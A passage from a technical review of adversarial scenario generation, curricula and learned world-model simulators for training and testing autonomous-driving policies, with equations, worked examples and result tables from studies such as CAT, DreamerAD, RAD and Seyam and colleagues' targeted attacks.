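where $f$ describes how the traffic moves and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of realistic behaviours. The traffic minimises the policy's reward and the policy maximises it. Without the limit to $\mathcal{F}$, the worst traffic would simply ram the car. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets uncertainty penalties as a soft form of this objective, in which the policy plans against an unfavourable model that still fits the data fairly well.

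*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) approximates the inner minimum without a diffusion model. A motion predictor proposes 32 paths for one opponent vehicle, each with a probability. The algorithm compares them with the five most recent paths that the policy drove in the same scene, and picks the opponent path with the highest product of probability and collision likelihood. For example, if the five drives are equally likely, the algorithm prefers a path with probability 0.10 that hits three of them (score 0.06) to a less plausible path with probability 0.02 that hits all five (score 0.02). Each scene takes about three seconds, compared with two to three minutes for STRIVE.

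Zhang, Li and colleagues trained policies in the MetaDrive simulator on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others. They trained the policies online, since the attacks depend on new drives.

| Training traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
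| Attacks fixed before training | 68.9% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Attacks on the current policy (CAT) | 72.5% | 13.4% | 28.2% |

The last column favours CAT because the test attacks come from the generator that CAT trained against. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) retested CAT with six learning algorithms. On CAT's own attacks, CAT-trained policies crashed in 31.3% of scenes and replay-trained policies in 36.8%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 15. Across five kinds of test traffic, the average crash rates were 27.9% for CAT and 32.0% for replay.

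The same study proposes ADV-0, which draws an opponent path $y$ with probability

$$P(y) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(y)\; e^{-J(\pi,y)/\tau}$$

This is the guidance formula again, with the policy's own return as the cost and $1/\tau$ as the strength. Because the attack targets the whole return, it also finds failures such as stalling at a junction. If three equally probable paths give the policy returns of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the worst path has a 67% chance of selection at $\tau = 0.1$, while the three are almost equally likely at $\tau = 5$. A value of 0.1 worked best in training. Always choosing the worst path gave poorer results, probably because it was too difficult for the policy early in training. ADV-0 had an average crash rate of 24.0% across the five kinds of traffic.

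The study also proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic, but the bound subtracts a large term. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is positive only if the KL divergence between the adversary's distribution and the traffic prior is less than about 0.0014, even for a policy that scores the maximum against the adversary. The bound supports keeping attacks close to normal traffic, but it gives no useful safety guarantee.

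A milder objective averages over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes, which is called conditional value at risk. In the junction example with the optimistic generator, 2% of outcomes are crashes. With $q = 10\%$, crashes make up 20% of the outcomes being averaged, so continuing scores −12 and the learner correctly brakes. But it would brake at any crash rate above 0.45%, compared with 4.5% for a learner that uses the plain average. If the true rate were 1%, braking would score 3.9 points less on average than continuing at every such junction. The objective gives more weight to crashes that the generator produces, but it can't account for crashes that the generator leaves out. If the generator showed none, the worst tenth would still be worth +10.

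### Over-cautious driving and curricula

The rule-based attacks in the CAT experiment made policies safer in recorded traffic partly by making them timid, as the drop of more than ten points in route completion shows. CAT may also make policies timid. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trained policies against attacks that followed a curriculum, a planned order of training scenes. In ordinary traffic, these policies completed 77% of the route, compared with 67% for CAT-trained ones, drove 29% faster on average, and collided slightly less often (16% compared with 18%).

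Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, attribute such caution to scenes that no policy could survive. They require every generated scene $\phi'$ to satisfy

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\phi') \ge \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

so that at least one policy can reach a minimum score $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. In practice they let a rule-based expert drive each scene, then fine-tune the generator to prefer attacks that the expert survives. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, while the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds. Even before the change, 96% of the scenes were solvable, so this step alone may not explain the whole benefit.

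The AlignADV system predicts the current policy's chance of success in each stored scene and weights the scene by one minus that chance. A scene with a 90% chance of success gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.8. An impossible scene would get the highest weight, so this curriculum depends on removing such scenes first. AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods it was compared with, and its policies had fewer collisions and completed more of the route.

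Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, use a score that drops impossible scenes automatically:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max\left(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\ 0\right), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is how much better a step turned out than the value estimate, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. In an easy scene the estimate is already right, and in a hopeless one it soon settles at the crash penalty, so both score near zero. A scene scores high when the policy sometimes does better than expected, so the policy still has something to learn from it. The algorithm stores high-scoring scenes and makes small changes to them, such as adding a car.

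They trained a camera-based policy with PPO in CARLA and tested it at unseen junctions without traffic lights. The results below are for the densest traffic, with a target speed of 3 m/s.

| Training scenes | Success | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 16% | 83% | 2.94 m/s |
| Random | 35% | 65% | 1.95 m/s |
| Curriculum | 56% | 44% | 2.27 m/s |

The curriculum policy was faster and safer than the one trained on random scenes, so its advantage did not come from extra caution. It still collided in 44% of runs. An offline learner could use the same score to decide which stored scenes to replay, as long as each scene keeps its realistic mix of outcomes.

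### Learning from near misses of good driving

A policy can also learn what to avoid without any new traffic. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a list of about 16,000 standard paths for each real scene, looking for ones that run within 0.3 to 1 m of the human driver's path on average but fail a safety check, for example by clipping a parked car that the human narrowly missed. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of the training samples.

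Their method, NegWAM, continues to train an existing planner on human driving and adds a loss for each unsafe path:

$$\max(0,\ 0.9\,a - d)$$

where $a$ is the distance from the unsafe path to the human one and $d$ the distance from the unsafe path to the planner's. If $a$ is 0.8 m and $d$ is 0.5 m, the loss is 0.22. If the planner matches the human, $d$ equals $a$ and the loss is zero, so the term never pushes the planner away from the human path. A second loss trains the network to rank the human path above the unsafe ones in the same scene.

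On a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, NegWAM raised the score from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. Extra training without the unsafe paths raised it only to 38.2, so most of the gain came from the new losses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had no separate validation set and compared settings on the test scenes, which may have inflated the result. NegWAM uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but its unsafe paths would also suit a Q-learner. With a crash penalty attached, they would supply the bad outcomes missing from recordings of careful driving.

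In closed-loop tests on HUGSIM, a simulator the planner had not trained on, the overall driving score rose from 27.2 to 30.6. All of the gain came from easy scenes, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 on hard scenes and from 12.6 to 10.8 on extreme ones.

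## Training a policy inside a learned simulator

Policy-guided diffusion generates new data four times during training to keep up with the changing policy. A more thorough solution is to build a simulator from driving logs and let the policy drive inside it, so that the training data always come from the current policy.

Each round starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, a vehicle model moves the ego vehicle, and the simulator generates what it would observe from its new position. After a few seconds of driving, the learning algorithm updates the policy, which then drives in the next round.

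This training is offline in that no real car has to drive, but it isn't offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the policy can try an action in the simulator and see the result. Researchers therefore mostly use online algorithms such as PPO, often with an added imitation loss, instead of conservative Q-learning.

The logs still lack dangerous actions such as a swerve into oncoming traffic, so the simulator has to extrapolate where the value network would otherwise have done so. Extrapolation also gets harder as the drive goes on. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator based on a video world model, notes that the policy acts on generated images and the world model continues from its own earlier output, so both depart from the recording.

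Training also tends to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose 100 manoeuvres are equally good in reality, but the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, typically 1 point. The manoeuvre with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is, and reinforcement learning will favour it. A test in the same simulator would show the same false gain. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore recommends testing the trained policy in the real environment or in a trusted simulator.

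### comma.ai: corrections from a model that sees the future

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) compares two simulators for training the steering policy of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system for production cars. The policy receives images from a wide-angle and a narrow-angle camera.

The first simulator uses reprojection, which shifts recorded pixels to the car's new viewpoint and fills in the gaps, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues did in their counterfactual test. It treats the scene as static, so a neighbouring car does not respond if the policy swerves towards it. It renders lighting incorrectly at night, and image faults usually limit the simulated car to within 4 m of its recorded position. A car that brakes 2 m/s² harder than the human did reaches that limit after two seconds.

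The second simulator is a diffusion world model with 500 million parameters. Goff and colleagues trained it on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. It generates five frames per second, with 15 denoising steps for each. It receives the last two seconds of video, the car's new position, and one second of real video from later in the recording. This future segment starts up to nine seconds into the clip, and the generated video has to lead up to it.

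The same network also predicts a path from the car's current position to that future moment. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, the path leads back to where the human driver went. A vehicle model converts the path into steering and acceleration, and the policy learns to imitate these corrections. This is imitation learning, since there is no reward, but it trains on the states that the policy itself reaches. It matches the case with the smaller worst-case error in Levine and colleagues' bound, except that the expert here is a learned model.

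Nearly every recording ends with the human driver safely on the road, so using the future segment makes nearly every simulated drive end that way too. In one published example, a traffic light turns green to match the future frames. The simulator can be used to teach the policy to return to its lane, but it can hardly ever produce a crash that follows from a bad decision.

Goff and colleagues tested the policies in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that none of them had trained in:

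| Training | Settled correctly in the lane | Completed the lane change | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojection simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Diffusion world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest open-loop error but did by far the worst in closed loop. The other two policies were tested in a different simulator from the ones they trained in, so their scores can't be due to faults in their training simulators. But the tests cover only lane keeping and lane changes, and the diffusion model did no better than the simpler reprojection method.

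### Reading the answer from the simulator's faults

Goff and colleagues describe how a policy can cheat in the reprojection simulator. The further the car is from its recorded position, the more the image smears, and the correct action is always to return to the recorded path. The policy can therefore steer correctly by using the smears instead of the lane markings, but this doesn't work on a real road, where there are no smears.

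Their remedy is to limit how much information the image network can pass on to the part that chooses the action. During training, they add random noise to the network's output until it can carry only about 700 bits. The capacity of each output number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A number with an SNR of 3 carries one bit, so 700 such numbers would use up the whole allowance. The network then has to keep what matters most for driving, and faint image faults are more likely to get lost. This makes cheating harder but does not rule it out, since a fault that is useful enough could still take up some of the 700 bits.

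The diffusion model has a different fault. When Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth 0.5 m shift to one side, the car in the generated video moved in the right direction but not the full distance. A policy trained in this simulator may learn that steering errors matter less than they do.

Over about two months, 500 openpilot users also made 47,047 trips on real roads with the reprojection policy and 40,026 with the world-model policy. Drivers had the system switched on for 48.1% of the distance with the first and 52.5% with the second. This shows that policies trained in learned simulators can steer real cars well enough for people to use them. The results are weak evidence of safety, because the drivers were supervising and a conventional cruise control handled the speed. The drivers or the roads could also explain the difference in use between the two policies.

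### DreamerAD: reinforcement learning without pictures

Epona, a diffusion world model that predicts driving video one frame at a time, needs 100 denoising steps and about two seconds per frame, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to one step and 0.03 seconds, a reported 80-fold speedup.

They did this by giving the network the size of the denoising step as an additional input. For the smallest steps, training works as usual. For a larger step of size $d$, the network takes two steps of size $d/2$, with predicted velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, and learns to reach the same place in one:

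$$v_{\text{target}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2)$$

Repeatedly doubling the step size eventually gives a single step from noise to frame. A four-second future at two frames a second then takes 0.24 seconds to generate instead of 16, so one GPU could generate a million of them in just under three days instead of about six months.

The policy trains on the compressed frames, and the system decodes them into images only when a researcher wants to look at them. Training has three stages:

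1. For each recorded scene, the researchers select 256 paths that end near the human driver's path and score them with NAVSIM's scoring program. The scores cover eight aspects of driving, such as collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.
2. A reward network learns to predict these scores from the frames that the world model generates for each path.
3. The policy proposes a path, and the algorithm samples similar ones from the selected set. The world model predicts what follows from each, the reward network scores them, and the policy shifts towards those that score above the group's average. Additional losses keep it close to human driving and to its earlier version.

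The reward is the logarithm of the safety scores multiplied by a combined score for progress, comfort and similar aspects. With all weights at 1, a collision score of 0.01 lowers the reward by 4.6 points, while halving the combined score lowers it by only 0.7, so good progress can't make up for a crash.

DreamerAD scored 87.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM v2, compared with 85.1 for Epona's planner. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 97.1% to 98.0%, while the progress score fell from 88.6 to 87.8. The total score was the same with one denoising step as with 16, and the one-step model is faster.

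The policy was trained in the world model but tested in NAVSIM, which calculates scores from recorded positions rather than generated frames, so exploiting the world model's faults would not raise its test score. But the reward network learned from the same program used to score the test, so part of the gain may come from learning how NAVSIM awards points. The training and test scenes also come from the same dataset.

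Yang, Zheng and colleagues keep the sampled paths near human ones because the world model tends to generate false futures for unusual actions. Each path must end within 5 m sideways and 10 m lengthwise of the human's position after four seconds. This limit also excludes emergency manoeuvres. A car that brakes steadily at 1.25 m/s² more than the human did ends up 10 m behind, so the policy never tries a sustained hard stop in a scene where the human kept going. In a comparison of sampling methods, two that explored more freely scored 86.6 and 87.0.

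AD-R1 (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness by trying to remove the optimistic bias from the world model. According to Yang, Zheng and colleagues, it trains the policy on occupancy, a 3D representation of which parts of the scene are filled. A program can detect a crash by checking whether the ego vehicle overlaps something solid, so the reward does not depend on interpreting images, though it still depends on the model placing other vehicles correctly.

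### Xiaomi: fine-tuning and testing in one world model

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) describes a larger system of this kind from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its world model takes a map, the positions of all road users and a first frame, and generates video for up to seven cameras in two denoising steps. The training data include about 78,000 simulated, generated and public clips of crashes and other unusual events, roughly 0.6% of the total. The last training stage, which speeds up the model, leaves these clips out.

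Xiaomi's team took a driving policy that already worked well and fine-tuned it with PPO inside this world model. The policy saw the generated video, but a program calculated the reward from positions. The reward includes progress, staying on the road, comfort and a penalty of 1 for a collision. A further term penalises a short time to collision $t$:

$$r = -\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{3-t}{1.5}\right)\right)$$

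The penalty is zero at 3 seconds, 0.5 at 2.25 seconds and 1 at 1.5 seconds or less. Because the reward is calculated from positions, the policy gains nothing by steering into views where the video model draws a crash badly. The images that the policy acts on can still be wrong.

The fine-tuned policy collided in 0.4% of 1,000 NAVSIM test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the best policy without this training. Its progress was almost the same (84.5% against 84.7%). The test scenes were new, but they ran in the same simulator used for training, and the reward measured much the same things as the test. The difference in collisions is only eight scenes.

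One of Xiaomi's illustrations suggests a fault that the policy could exploit. A stopped vehicle blocks the lane, and the original policy waits behind it until another car rear-ends the policy's car. The fine-tuned policy drives around the obstacle. A real driver would normally stop behind a waiting car, so the simulated one was probably following a fixed path. If so, the policy was learning that waiting is dangerous, which is often false.

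Xiaomi compared its simulator with real driving by running six versions of its driving policy in both. Their ranking in the simulator matched their ranking in the road tests for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, negative presumably because a high score in one test corresponds to a low error rate in the other. With only six policies, a correlation of −0.88 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to −0.99. The comparison also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned policy's gain carries over to the road.

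*X-World 1.6* (2026), published in the same month, describes similar training in a world model. Road testers noticed that the resulting policy drove better, but the paper gives no figures.

### RAD: rebuilding recorded scenes

A simulator can also reconstruct recorded scenes instead of generating new ones. For *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of driving and rebuilt each one with 3D Gaussian splatting. They used 3,968 scenes for training and 337 for testing.

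The policy first learned to imitate human drivers, then trained with PPO in the rebuilt scenes. It received penalties for hitting moving or fixed objects and for straying too far from the human's path or direction. Any of these events ended the drive, because the rendered images usually become noisy afterwards. Ending the drive keeps the policy from learning from the worst images, but the policy also never practises recovering from a large error.

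Gao and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation of real drivers. The mix made a large difference:

| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Test scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.24 m |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.27 m |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.26 m |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.32 m |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 0.35 m |

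The best competing imitation method collided in 27.0% of the scenes, three times as often as RAD. The fairer comparison is with the same network trained only by imitation, which collided in 22.9%. The researchers also appear to have compared settings on the final test scenes, which would make the best setting's result look better than it would on new scenes.

The training and test scenes were different but came from the same type of simulator. Other road users in this simulator follow their recorded paths, so a policy can learn to rely on cars never reacting to it. One term in RAD's training objective encourages the car to speed up when a vehicle is about to hit it from behind. In replayed traffic this is often the only way to avoid a crash, but on a real road the driver behind would usually brake.

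Splatting shows the policy real streets and cars near the recorded route, but it does not show how a driver would respond to a new action. Gao and colleagues also report weak results for pedestrians, views the cameras missed, and low light.

### RAD-2: moving the map instead of the camera

Gao, Chen and colleagues went on to build a much faster simulator, which they describe in *RAD-2* (2026). They chose not to use generative world models, because these take a lot of compute and drift over long drives. Their driving network already turns camera images into a grid of features that describes the scene from above. The new simulator, BEV-Warp, takes this grid from the recording and shifts or rotates it to match the car's simulated position:

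$$M = P^{-1}P^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $P$ is the simulated position and heading, $P^{\text{ref}}$ the recorded one, and $M$ the transformation that the simulator applies to the grid. If the simulated car is 1 m to the left of its recorded position, everything around it moves 1 m to the right. The simulator does this without rendering or denoising.

Because the simulator is simple, if a lorry hid a cyclist from the recorded position, the cyclist stays hidden even after the simulated car moves to where the cyclist would be visible. Traffic also follows the recording. A policy that works directly on pixels can't use this simulator.

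RAD-2's policy has a diffusion model that proposes paths and a second network that ranks them. Reinforcement learning trains the ranking network on the results of simulated drives. The diffusion model then trains on its own paths, slowed down where a crash was near and sped up where the car fell behind without danger.

On 512 test clips in BEV-Warp, RAD-2 collided in 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary diffusion planner. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose clips that were likely to go wrong. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault fell from 26.4% to 9.2%. About three fifths of RAD-2's collisions were therefore not its fault, and replayed traffic may have caused many of them.

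The researchers also evaluated RAD-2 in splatted scenes, where it collided in 25.0% of 256 clips, compared with 28.1% for RAD. This did not test transfer, because they first retrained the ranking network in splatted scenes, which could have removed any tendency to exploit BEV-Warp's shifted grids. Running the BEV-Warp policy there without retraining would have tested transfer directly. The researchers also drove RAD-2 on real roads and report better perceived safety and smoothness.

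### Training on positions and testing elsewhere

*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on recorded moments with their real camera images, without generating any. At each moment, the policy chooses a route and then samples 32 target speeds. For each speed, a program moves boxes on a map for two seconds and calculates the reward from collisions, lane markings, progress and distance from the recorded path. The policy learns to choose speeds by reinforcement learning and routes by imitation.

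A prediction network, not a diffusion model, predicts how the other road users move. It takes the policy's plan as an input, so they respond to that plan. Gao, Zhang and colleagues checked this with 200 invented cases in which the ego vehicle suddenly brakes or pulls out. The predicted traffic still hit the ego vehicle in 70 cases, but the better of two alternatives hit it in 147.

PerlAD trained in a simulator with simplified traffic, using 1,000 clips of an expert program driving in CARLA. It was then tested on 220 complete drives in CARLA itself, where its driving score was 78.7, compared with 71.4 for the best earlier reinforcement learning method. Because the test used a different simulator, faults in the simplified traffic can't have raised this score unless CARLA's traffic has the same faults.

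On a smaller set of ten routes, imitating the expert's speeds gave a score of 32.8. Reinforcement learning in replayed traffic accounted for most of the gain, raising the score to 65.0. Aligning the route and speed planners raised it to 70.3, and reactive traffic raised it to 74.0 and cut collisions from 0.20 to 0.09 per 100 m.

*DriveZero* (2026) also avoids rendering. One model, which has access to information that cameras don't provide, learns to drive in a closed-loop simulator, and a camera-based policy then learns to copy its paths. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports scores of 94.8 for DriveZero on NAVSIM v1.1 and 88.7 for DreamerAD on version 1. The two systems use different image networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

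Both approaches limit what the camera network can learn. PerlAD's cars can brake, turn and collide on the map, but the images always come from the expert's drive, so they never show what the road looks like after the policy makes a mistake. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that the gains levelled off once about 30% of the training samples used reactive traffic, and they attribute this to the limited coverage of the recorded images. As a next step, they propose a world model that also predicts the camera features.

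## Tests of the trained policies in unseen situations

Generated scenarios are worth adding only if they help the policy handle situations it did not encounter in training. Researchers use "unseen" in at least five senses, and a policy that succeeds in one kind of unseen situation may fail in another.

| What is new to the policy | Example |
|---|---|
| The scene, but not the kind of scene | DreamerAD trained and tested on different NAVSIM recordings |
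| The town, weather or light | DiDrive drove in a CARLA town that its data did not include |
| The type of hazard | A policy that trained on cut-ins meets an oncoming car in its own lane |
| The simulator | comma.ai's policies drove in MetaDrive, where none of them had trained |
| The real road | openpilot users drove with the same policies |

Good results on new scenes of a familiar kind mainly show that the policy has not memorised its training scenarios. A new simulator is a harder test because the policy can't exploit the faults of the one it was trained in. There is little evidence from real roads, and most of it comes from comma.ai's users.

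New types of hazard are the main reason for generating dangerous scenarios, but none of the studies below tested a policy on a type of hazard deliberately excluded from both the logs and the generated scenes.

### No study has all the parts

A full test of the approach requires training a driving policy with offline reinforcement learning on scenarios generated by a diffusion model, then evaluating it in held-out situations. Searches of research papers up to December 2026 found no such study, though the searches were not exhaustive.

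Several related studies do not train reinforcement learning policies on diffusion-generated scenarios. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) applies offline reinforcement learning to nuPlan logs and also tests on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactive scenes. Its diffusion model is the driving policy, as in DiDrive, and generates no traffic. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) produce new camera views with Gaussian splatting instead of diffusion. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a video diffusion model, but its planner learns by imitation.

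In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) train a planner called SafeFusion on simulator scores without imitation, but they generate the collisions with a transformer. In *Beyond the Map*, a 2025 conference paper, Nagar and Das use diffusion to disturb the policy's internal features and train the policy online.

| Study | Held-out test | What is missing |
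|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Policy Support* | Difficult interactive scenes | Generated scenarios |
| Guo and colleagues (DiDrive) | New CARLA town | Generated scenarios |
| Seyam and colleagues | Collision scenes in another simulator | Reinforcement learning; diffusion only draws the images |
| Lin and colleagues (MPA) | New city, ten staged dangers | Diffusion generator |
| Tian and colleagues (SimScale) | New scenes, real and rendered | Diffusion generator; mostly imitation |
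| Wang, Yang and colleagues (Drive&Gen) | Recordings of rain and night | Reinforcement learning |
| Wang, Lan and colleagues (SafeFusion) | 200 generated collision scenes | Diffusion generator |
| Nagar and Das | New CARLA town and weather | Generated scenarios; offline learning |
| Lu, Yao and colleagues (RISE) | New generated clips and NAVSIM scenes | Reinforcement learning |
| Rowe and colleagues (Scenario Dreamer) | Generated scenes | Offline learning; training on the generated scenes |
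| Yang, Zheng and colleagues (DreamerAD) | New NAVSIM scenes | Offline learning in the strict sense |
| Aalto thesis on synthetic transitions | New dynamics parameters | Driving |

### Fifty scenes aimed at one planner

The October 2026 study by Seyam and colleagues has the best controls of the group. They test SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two published planners that learned by imitation to drive from camera images. The tests run in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes by neural rendering and adds a vehicle that is stationary in the planner's path, approaching head-on or coming from the side.

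Seyam and colleagues first examined why the planners crash. DiffusionDrive collided in 29% of the episodes. Its detector had picked up the other vehicle in 95.9% of those collisions, and SparseDrive's had done so in 95.8% of its collisions. Perception had worked in these cases, so the fault lay in the choice of path, and they decided to retrain only the layers that make this choice.

They wanted scenes in which this particular planner fails. The direct method would be to try an attack, render it, run the planner on the images and adjust the attack. But rendering one 5.4-second clip for six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and a search of this kind for 50 scenes would need about 4,300. They therefore built a cheap stand-in for the planner and worked in four steps:

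1. Copy the planner's path-choosing layers and freeze them. Put a small network $A$ in front that computes, from a map with boxes, the features these layers normally receive from the cameras.
2. Choose the acceleration and steering of one attacking vehicle by gradient descent, so that it meets the path the stand-in plans. A grid of approach angles and arrival times forces the search to find different attacks.
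3. Hold the attacker's path fixed and search for the ego path that keeps the greatest distance from it. Reject the scene if no path stays 4 m clear after a one-second reaction delay. This removed 15% of the attacks.
4. Render the surviving scenes with MagicDrive-V2 and train the planner to imitate the escape paths, mixed with ordinary recordings.

The training loss for the small network is

$$L = \|A(b)-c\|^2 + 0.1\,\|\hat\pi(b)-\tau\|^2$$

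where $b$ is the map with boxes, $c$ the features that the real planner computed for the same moment, $\tau$ the path it chose and $\hat\pi$ the stand-in. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering about 70. Diffusion enters only in the last step, where it draws the images, and in DiffusionDrive itself.

On nuScenes validation samples, the real planner collided in 60% to 67% of the cases where the stand-in predicted a collision, compared with a base rate of about 1.5%. But the stand-in failed to predict over 40% of the real planner's collisions. In the finished videos, the original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes, and DiffusionDrive did so in 26 of its own 50.

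Seyam and colleagues compared the targeted scenes with three other kinds of training data, using 50 scenes of each kind and the same video generator and fine-tuning procedure. The recovery scenes have no attacker and show the ego vehicle returning from a displaced position. The scripted scenes contain stationary and oncoming vehicles. In the close-pass scenes, a vehicle comes near the recorded ego path without touching it, and the planner imitates the recorded human path.

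| Training scenes | SparseDrive, closed-loop collisions | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop collisions | DiffusionDrive, open-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Close passes | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Targeted | 12.2% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

The results for the fine-tuned policies are averages over three runs. For DiffusionDrive with targeted scenes, the standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points, well below the 15-point lead over the next best training data. Performance on normal nuScenes scenes hardly changed. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 0.094% to 0.088% and DiffusionDrive's from 0.079% to 0.071%, though SparseDrive's path error grew by about a tenth.

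The open-loop column comes from Challenger, a set of generated videos in which another vehicle passes close by. For DiffusionDrive, it gives nearly the opposite ranking to the closed-loop tests, with the close-pass scenes best and the targeted scenes worst of the four kinds of added data. One cause is that the close-pass training scenes and the open-loop test use the same style of attack and the same video generator. The test's reference path also ignores the attacker, so a planner that swerves moves away from that path. For SparseDrive, the open-loop rates roughly followed the closed-loop ones, but the open-loop rates all lay between 0.86% and 1.00%. A researcher with only the open-loop scores could not have known which planner's scores were misleading.

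Part of the lead over the scripted scenes comes from the escape paths, since the scripted scenes in the table used paths from another expert program. With escape paths from the method by Seyam and colleagues, the same scripted scenes brought DiffusionDrive down to 30.8% instead of 34.3%. The choice of attacks accounts for the remaining 11.6 points of the original 15.1-point lead. Stopping usually works with one attacker and no cross traffic, and teaching the planner simply to brake as hard as possible gave 33.1%, only about two points worse than using the escape search.

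Both planners also did worse after training on the other's scenes, and the difference was larger for DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive collided in 12.2% of test scenes after training on its own scenes and 15.7% after training on DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive collided in 19.2% after training on its own scenes and 30.8% after training on SparseDrive's, which is no better than after training on the scripted scenes with good escape paths. For both planners, all three runs on the planner's own scenes scored higher than all three runs on the other's. If the source of the scenes made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of this result for each planner.

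If scenes most help the planner they were designed against, any fixed dataset of dangerous scenarios will become less useful each time the planner changes, and an offline learner would need fresh scenes much as policy-guided diffusion needs fresh transitions. But results from two planners are weak evidence for a general rule, and SparseDrive still kept almost four fifths of its gain when it trained on the other planner's scenes.

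Head-on threats were a partly new hazard for DiffusionDrive, because the attacks found against it were mostly cut-ins. Training on these targeted scenes still raised its score in head-on tests from 3.22 to 3.86 out of 5, while the scripted scenes, which did include oncoming vehicles, raised it only to 3.30. DiffusionDrive may have learned to react to approaching vehicles in general. For SparseDrive, however, targeted scenes led to a lower head-on score (4.01) than scripted scenes (4.13) or close passes (4.28).

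NeuroNCAP renders its images differently from MagicDrive-V2, so the planners' improvement did not come from learning the flaws of one image generator. The tests are still limited, since they use only one closed-loop simulator and each scene has one attacker and no pedestrians or cyclists. They also lack a control run in which the planners were fine-tuned on ordinary recordings alone.

### A new city and ten staged dangers

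MPA, a method by Lin and colleagues, uses generated driving to correct an already trained planner. They started with three planners trained by imitation, UniAD, VAD and LTF. In HUGSIM, a simulator based on Gaussian splatting, they had the ego vehicle follow a planner's paths after rotating them, shortening them or adding noise. They kept the drives with the highest reward and discarded those that strayed too far from the recording.

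This fixed set of simulated drives trains two components. A diffusion model learns to correct the planner's path towards the most rewarding one. A value model learns to predict the total reward over the next steps, split into four parts:

$$Q = w_1 Q_{\text{route}} + w_2 Q_{\text{lane}} + w_3 Q_{\text{collision}} + w_4 Q_{\text{speed}}$$

As the car drives, the diffusion model proposes 20 corrected paths and the car follows the one with the highest $Q$. This is close to offline reinforcement learning because the values come from a fixed dataset, but they are used only to choose among paths, not to train the diffusion model.

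Lin and colleagues tested the trained policies on 70 Singapore scenes that also supplied the training drives, 70 new scenes from Boston, and 10 scenes with one or more added vehicles that challenge the ego vehicle. Each cell below shows the share of the route completed and a collision-avoidance score, both out of 100.

| Test | VAD alone | VAD with MPA | LTF alone | LTF with MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
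| Singapore, training scenes | 50.1, 68.4 | 94.9, 75.4 | 65.2, 71.3 | 93.1, 70.8 |
| Boston, new scenes | 45.4, 64.8 | 90.9, 71.0 | 63.3, 64.8 | 91.8, 68.3 |
| Ten staged dangers | 25.4, 77.0 | 96.6, 79.8 | 35.1, 80.9 | 87.3, 72.0 |

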